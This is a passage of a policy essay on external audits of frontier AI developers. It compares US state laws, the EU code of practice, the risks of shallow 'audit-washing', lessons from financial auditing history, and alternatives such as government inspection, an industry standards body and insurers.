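Binding rules for frontier developers are stronger on enforcement, but most of them don't require an audit.

| Rule | Outside examination | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Takes effect in January 2027 |
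| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | External evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary, but linked to binding law |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. METR negotiated a similar provision at Anthropic that lets it describe redactions.

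California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a promise of outside testing in a framework becomes enforceable there, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is a real improvement on the White House accord, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI's promise to use outside evaluators "when available and feasible", for example, would be very hard to break.

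Anthropic now has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Mowshowitz recounts that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right, since a company that can be fined for breaking a rule has good reason to keep the rule flexible. If so, an auditor who checked the company only against the legally binding framework would be using the less demanding of the two documents.

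New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incident reports. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a financial news site. Incident reports could help an auditor decide where to look, and a serious incident soon after a clean opinion would be a reason to examine the audit. Neither law gives outsiders the access they need to find a fault before it causes an incident.

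Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law also requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, which is more than the accord asks for, although this requirement leaves a lot to interpretation.

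The gap before 2028 could help Illinois officials and courts, who will have to decide what "financially independent" means. By then they could look at about a year of voluntary audits under the accord to see which arrangements worked. But they might also treat whatever the six companies had been doing as the standard, as American judges did with employers' equal opportunity offices. If the first auditors under the accord are consultants chosen by managers, Illinois could end up accepting such consultants as financially independent.

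Much will also depend on whether those auditors compare the developer only with its own framework or also with outside criteria. Using only the framework would reward developers for promising less, but no state has yet settled on a set of outside criteria.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed provisions on outside evaluation. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own testing. The two main exceptions are for a new model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that searched early and publicly for a qualified evaluator but failed to find one.

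The second exception reflects a real shortage, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. A failed search is convincing only if outsiders can see the terms, including the time, the access and the right to publish. The first exception also has a weakness, because similarity is partly a matter of judgement and the developer judges it first.

Under the code, the developer has to give the EU's AI Office any available evaluation reports, subject to confidentiality agreements, and evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The public may get only a summary of the developer's safety documents, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks. This protects secrets, but a hospital can therefore see much less than the regulator and has to rely on the regulator to act.

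Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which partly addresses the objection that developers choose their own evaluators. None of the American state laws in the table is known to grant a comparable power. The Commission still has to use this power, since New York City's experience shows that such powers achieve little when regulators don't use them.

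The American rules could also disappear. Congress has a bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, and a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn was a variation on it. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. A single national law would spare developers several sets of rules, and it could require better audits than Illinois does. But if Congress overrode state laws without requiring audits of its own, the Illinois requirement could end before the first audit took place.

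## Is a weak audit better than none?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, most outside examinations of American frontier developers will be voluntary, and many will be shallow. Supporters defend shallow audits because they expect better ones to follow, while critics think shallow audits get in the way of something better.

### The case for starting low

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the starting point for all frontier AI. They concede that some other industries would not call such a light examination an audit, but they compare it with current practice, in which companies mostly assess themselves. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, as saying that the companies "kind of write their own rules." An outside auditor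 with three weeks and limited access will miss a lot, but doesn't work for the managers who want to release the model on time.

Weak audits could also lead to better ones, because people learn to audit by auditing, and few have done it at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues note that testing laboratories for consumer products multiplied once enough manufacturers wanted their services. They also fear that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting. If a law required AAL-3 audits next year, somebody would probably sell a superficial report and call it an AAL-3 audit.

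Early audits also set expectations. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms on access and disclosure as "soft law" that affects what governments can realistically demand later. For example, now that METR has worked inside Anthropic, another developer will find it harder to tell a legislature that such access is impossible. Lawmakers and customers could ask for more as models become more capable, beginning with AAL-2 for the leading companies.

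These supporters defend weak audits that are honestly labeled as weak. But they warn that giving developers a broad shield against lawsuits in exchange for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors" would leave almost everyone worse off.

### The case against

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu called the main worry "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund. Like greenwashing, it lets a company take credit for work it hasn't done. They argued that an audit without clear standards gives false assurance that a company is following laws and norms. Customers might ask harder questions if the company had no certificate to show them.

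A clean opinion can also protect the company from blame. Brundage and colleagues count this protection among the benefits of auditing, but it could help a careless developer with a weak audit as much as a careful developer. An injured patient would then have to persuade a judge that the certificate meant little. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, which supports outside assessment, warned that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

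AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) goes further, arguing that audits are displacing rules that would forbid some practices outright. An audit requires a company to inspect and document its system, which the company can treat as a cost of doing business, whereas a ban could end a product. The institute notes that industry is comfortable with the milder approach. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and praised voluntary frameworks.

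This objection applies to strong audits too. Suppose a city wants to use facial recognition to watch every street, and an excellent audit shows that the software is equally accurate for everyone. Residents may still object to being watched, which the audit doesn't address. The AI Now Institute does value some outside scrutiny. It reserves the term "third-party audit" for work such as *Gender Shades*, done by journalists and researchers who have no contract with the company, and calls paid auditors second parties.

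Weak audits can also give the firms that sell them a reason to lobby against stricter ones. A firm that has trained hundreds of people to check documents would lose money if the law began to require difficult technical tests. Firms already sell AI audits without agreed standards, and Deloitte proposed using its own methods where Europe's Digital Services Act specified none. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

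### Can readers tell a weak audit from a strong one?

Whether a weak audit gives false comfort depends on what readers do after they see the certificate. In the invented group of 1,000 developers, 300 have bad practice. The table shows how many of those 300 a hospital would still find acceptable if we assume that its own checks would catch half of them and that it rejects any developer that fails an audit.

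| | Hospital keeps checking | Hospital stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 150 | 300 |
| Weak audit (catches 10%) | 135 | 270 |
| Strong audit (catches 80%) | 30 | 60 |

The weak audit helps a little if hospitals keep checking developers as before. If a share *f* of them stop checking because they trust the certificate, the average hospital accepts 135 + 135*f* bad developers. That exceeds 150, the number with no audit, once *f* passes one in nine. The strong audit is better than no audit even if every hospital stops checking.

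Even the weak audit slightly helps a small clinic that could never have checked a frontier developer itself, because the clinic has no checks of its own to give up. The audit harms buyers who would otherwise have done some checking themselves.

The history of American financial audits suggests that even experienced readers struggle to judge them. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in which the public tends to believe that a clean opinion rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

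Investors had good reason to study the quality of Arthur Andersen's audits because their own money was at stake. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in January 2002, after the firm admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) attributed much of the fall to other news, partly because many of those clients were energy companies. At best, investors marked the clients down only after a scandal, and if Nelson, Price and Rountree are right, there is little sign that they did so even then.

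Labels work better when readers are experts. American banks that lend to private companies know the difference between an audit and a "review", a cheaper service in which the accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures, and they can ask for whichever suits the loan. This gives some support to the idea of assurance levels, but loan officers read such reports for a living, while a hospital purchasing officer who sees "AAL-1" for the first time could easily take it for a mark of quality.

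### Do standards rise or settle?

In 1933 Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, told a Senate committee that his members checked the work of companies' own accountants. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress did not create an independent body to inspect the auditors of public companies until 2002, after Enron collapsed.

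Standards did rise in between, usually because something had gone wrong. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Price Waterhouse had approved the accounts without looking at the stock, which was normal practice at the time. In 1939 the profession told auditors to observe stock counts and to confirm debts with the customers who supposedly owed them.

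Attempts to tighten the rules before a disaster were less successful. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Large accounting firms and some members of Congress fought the proposal, and the SEC settled for a weaker rule. Congress imposed much of the proposed ban two years later. The firms' opposition supports the critics' fear that an established audit industry will defend weak standards that suit it.

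Brundage and colleagues see the pattern in other industries. For example, American law began to require safety approval for new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. In their more hopeful example, aviation leaders themselves campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought too few people would fly until the government made flying safer. AI developers who want to sell to hospitals and banks have a similar interest.

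The history of financial auditing is only a partial guide to AI audits. AI tests become obsolete within months, so auditors have to keep revising them, which gives reformers more chances to improve standards than they had in accounting. But accounting scandals mostly cost people money, and people could write better rules afterward. An AI failure might cause a pandemic, so waiting for a scandal is a much worse way to improve standards for AI audits than it was for accounting.

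### Do audits displace regulation or prepare for it?

Voluntary audits were common in America before the law required them. The economist George Benston found that outside accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926. When Congress required audited accounts in 1933 from companies selling new securities to the public, a profession was ready to do the work. People who favor starting with weak audits can fairly count this as a success.

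But at the same hearing, a senator suggested that the government might employ several hundred accountants to do the audits instead. Carter answered that the right people would not leave private practice for government jobs. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about AI experts today. The voluntary audits of the 1920s therefore helped bring about the law, and made it easier for Congress to leave auditors dependent on the companies they audited.

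A clearer case of displacement comes from the 1970s. In 1976 the staff of a Senate subcommittee criticised the large accounting firms for their closeness to clients, and a House bill in 1978 would have created a regulator for them. By then the profession had set up its own system of firms reviewing each other, and the bill died. In 2001, the year Enron collapsed, Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Andersen, and gave it a clean report.

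Farley and Lansang (2025) conclude from financial auditing that governments should require AI audits and oversee the auditors. That would make audits part of regulation instead of a substitute for it. But financial auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, while AI laws contain few comparable rules about safety. Brundage and colleagues note that most existing laws require a developer to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. Early AI audits could therefore displace more regulation than financial audits did, because the rules that would compete with them do not exist yet.

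So far, voluntary reviews have not stopped legislators from pursuing mandatory ones. Illinois passed its audit requirement before the White House accord, and OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI may support the bill because it wants the scrutiny, or because it prefers evaluators to stricter rules.

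On this evidence, a weak audit is worth having as a temporary measure. The audit report should state its level of assurance in words a buyer can understand, and courts should not treat a clean opinion as proof of care. Lawmakers should also set the date for a stricter audit before the industry gets used to the weak one. The American record suggests that, without a date, the stricter audit could be delayed until the next disaster.

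### Government inspectors

Critics of weak audits usually want something else in their place. The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

| | Independence | Access | Publication rights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspection | Needs no fees from developers, but is open to political pressure | Can have legal powers, but often lacks experts | May keep findings secret for security reasons | Strong if the agency acts |
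| Industry-funded standards body | Depends on developers for money | Models shortly before release | Not covered in the proposal | None at first, then a possible ban from the US market |
| Insurers | Lose money if they miss a fault, but compete for clients | Whatever the client agrees to | Usually keep findings private | Higher prices or no cover |

The AI Now Institute contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections by regulators. One of its examples is Trivago, a hotel price comparison website. Australia's competition regulator suspected that the site was misleading customers, and experts examined its ranking algorithm for the court case. In about two-thirds of listings, the offer that Trivago highlighted cost more than another offer for the same hotel. The algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago per click. The court later ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million.

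The inspection worked because it was already illegal to mislead customers, so the experts had a precise question to answer. No comparable rule specifies how well a developer must prepare for a rare disaster. Inspectors must also be willing to investigate, and New York City's department mostly was not.

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but politicians can replace them. The head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. Testers who see this may become cautious about findings that would embarrass the administration or a company it favours.

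An agency that lacks experts may also hand the work back to the company. Brundage and colleagues report that the American aviation regulator delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In an internal survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Passengers had probably assumed that the regulator checked the plane before approving it.

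### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the brokers and overseen by the SEC. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed with him on outside testing and a standards body. By September, leaders from the three companies were discussing how to create such a body, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

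In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the body to define frontier models by their benchmark scores. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough.

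If there were a single body, developers could not shop for a lenient auditor, and the threat of losing the American market would be stronger than any a private auditor could make. But developers would still provide most of the money, and Hassabis would have them help design the early tests, though the body would later write its own secret ones.

FINRA's record shows the risk. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label, although SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes and may have an interest in finding fault.

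FINRA's predecessor had a worse record. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the predecessor had failed to police the dealers who funded and helped to run it. The professors could detect the pattern because the prices were public. Hassabis's essay doesn't commit the new body to publishing its test results, so outsiders might have no way to detect similar problems in AI.

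His plan also ties the review to a model's release. The model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so it might never have reached the testers. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks the plan also needs a precise route from voluntary to compulsory testing. Bengio also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the body's standards, so the body would not replace third-party audits.

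### Insurers who demand audits

Insurers have improved safety before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Electrical fires were common enough then for insurers to learn which products caused claims. An insurer that covers an AI system's everyday mistakes could learn in the same way, and could charge customers less for using audited models.

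Catastrophes are different, because an insurer limits how much it will pay. Suppose that a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that would cost society $50 billion, and that its policy pays at most $500 million. An audit that halved the chance would save society an expected $250 million a year (0.005 × $50 billion) but save the insurer only $2.5 million (0.005 × $500 million). The insurer might pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, but it would not pay $4 million for a deeper one, even if only the deeper one could halve the chance. A law requiring developers to carry more cover would narrow this gap, if any insurer would sell it. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers are already moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

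Insurers can have conflicts of interest too. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards for AI systems, sells insurance and has donated to the institute that Brundage founded to promote audits. Brundage told Kahn that the company values audits as a check on whether clients follow its standards. But it also needs to sell policies, and a rival with an easier audit could take its customers.

An insurer that finds a serious fault can raise its price or turn the developer away, and has little reason to tell anyone else. The developer can then apply to another insurer, which may not know about the fault.
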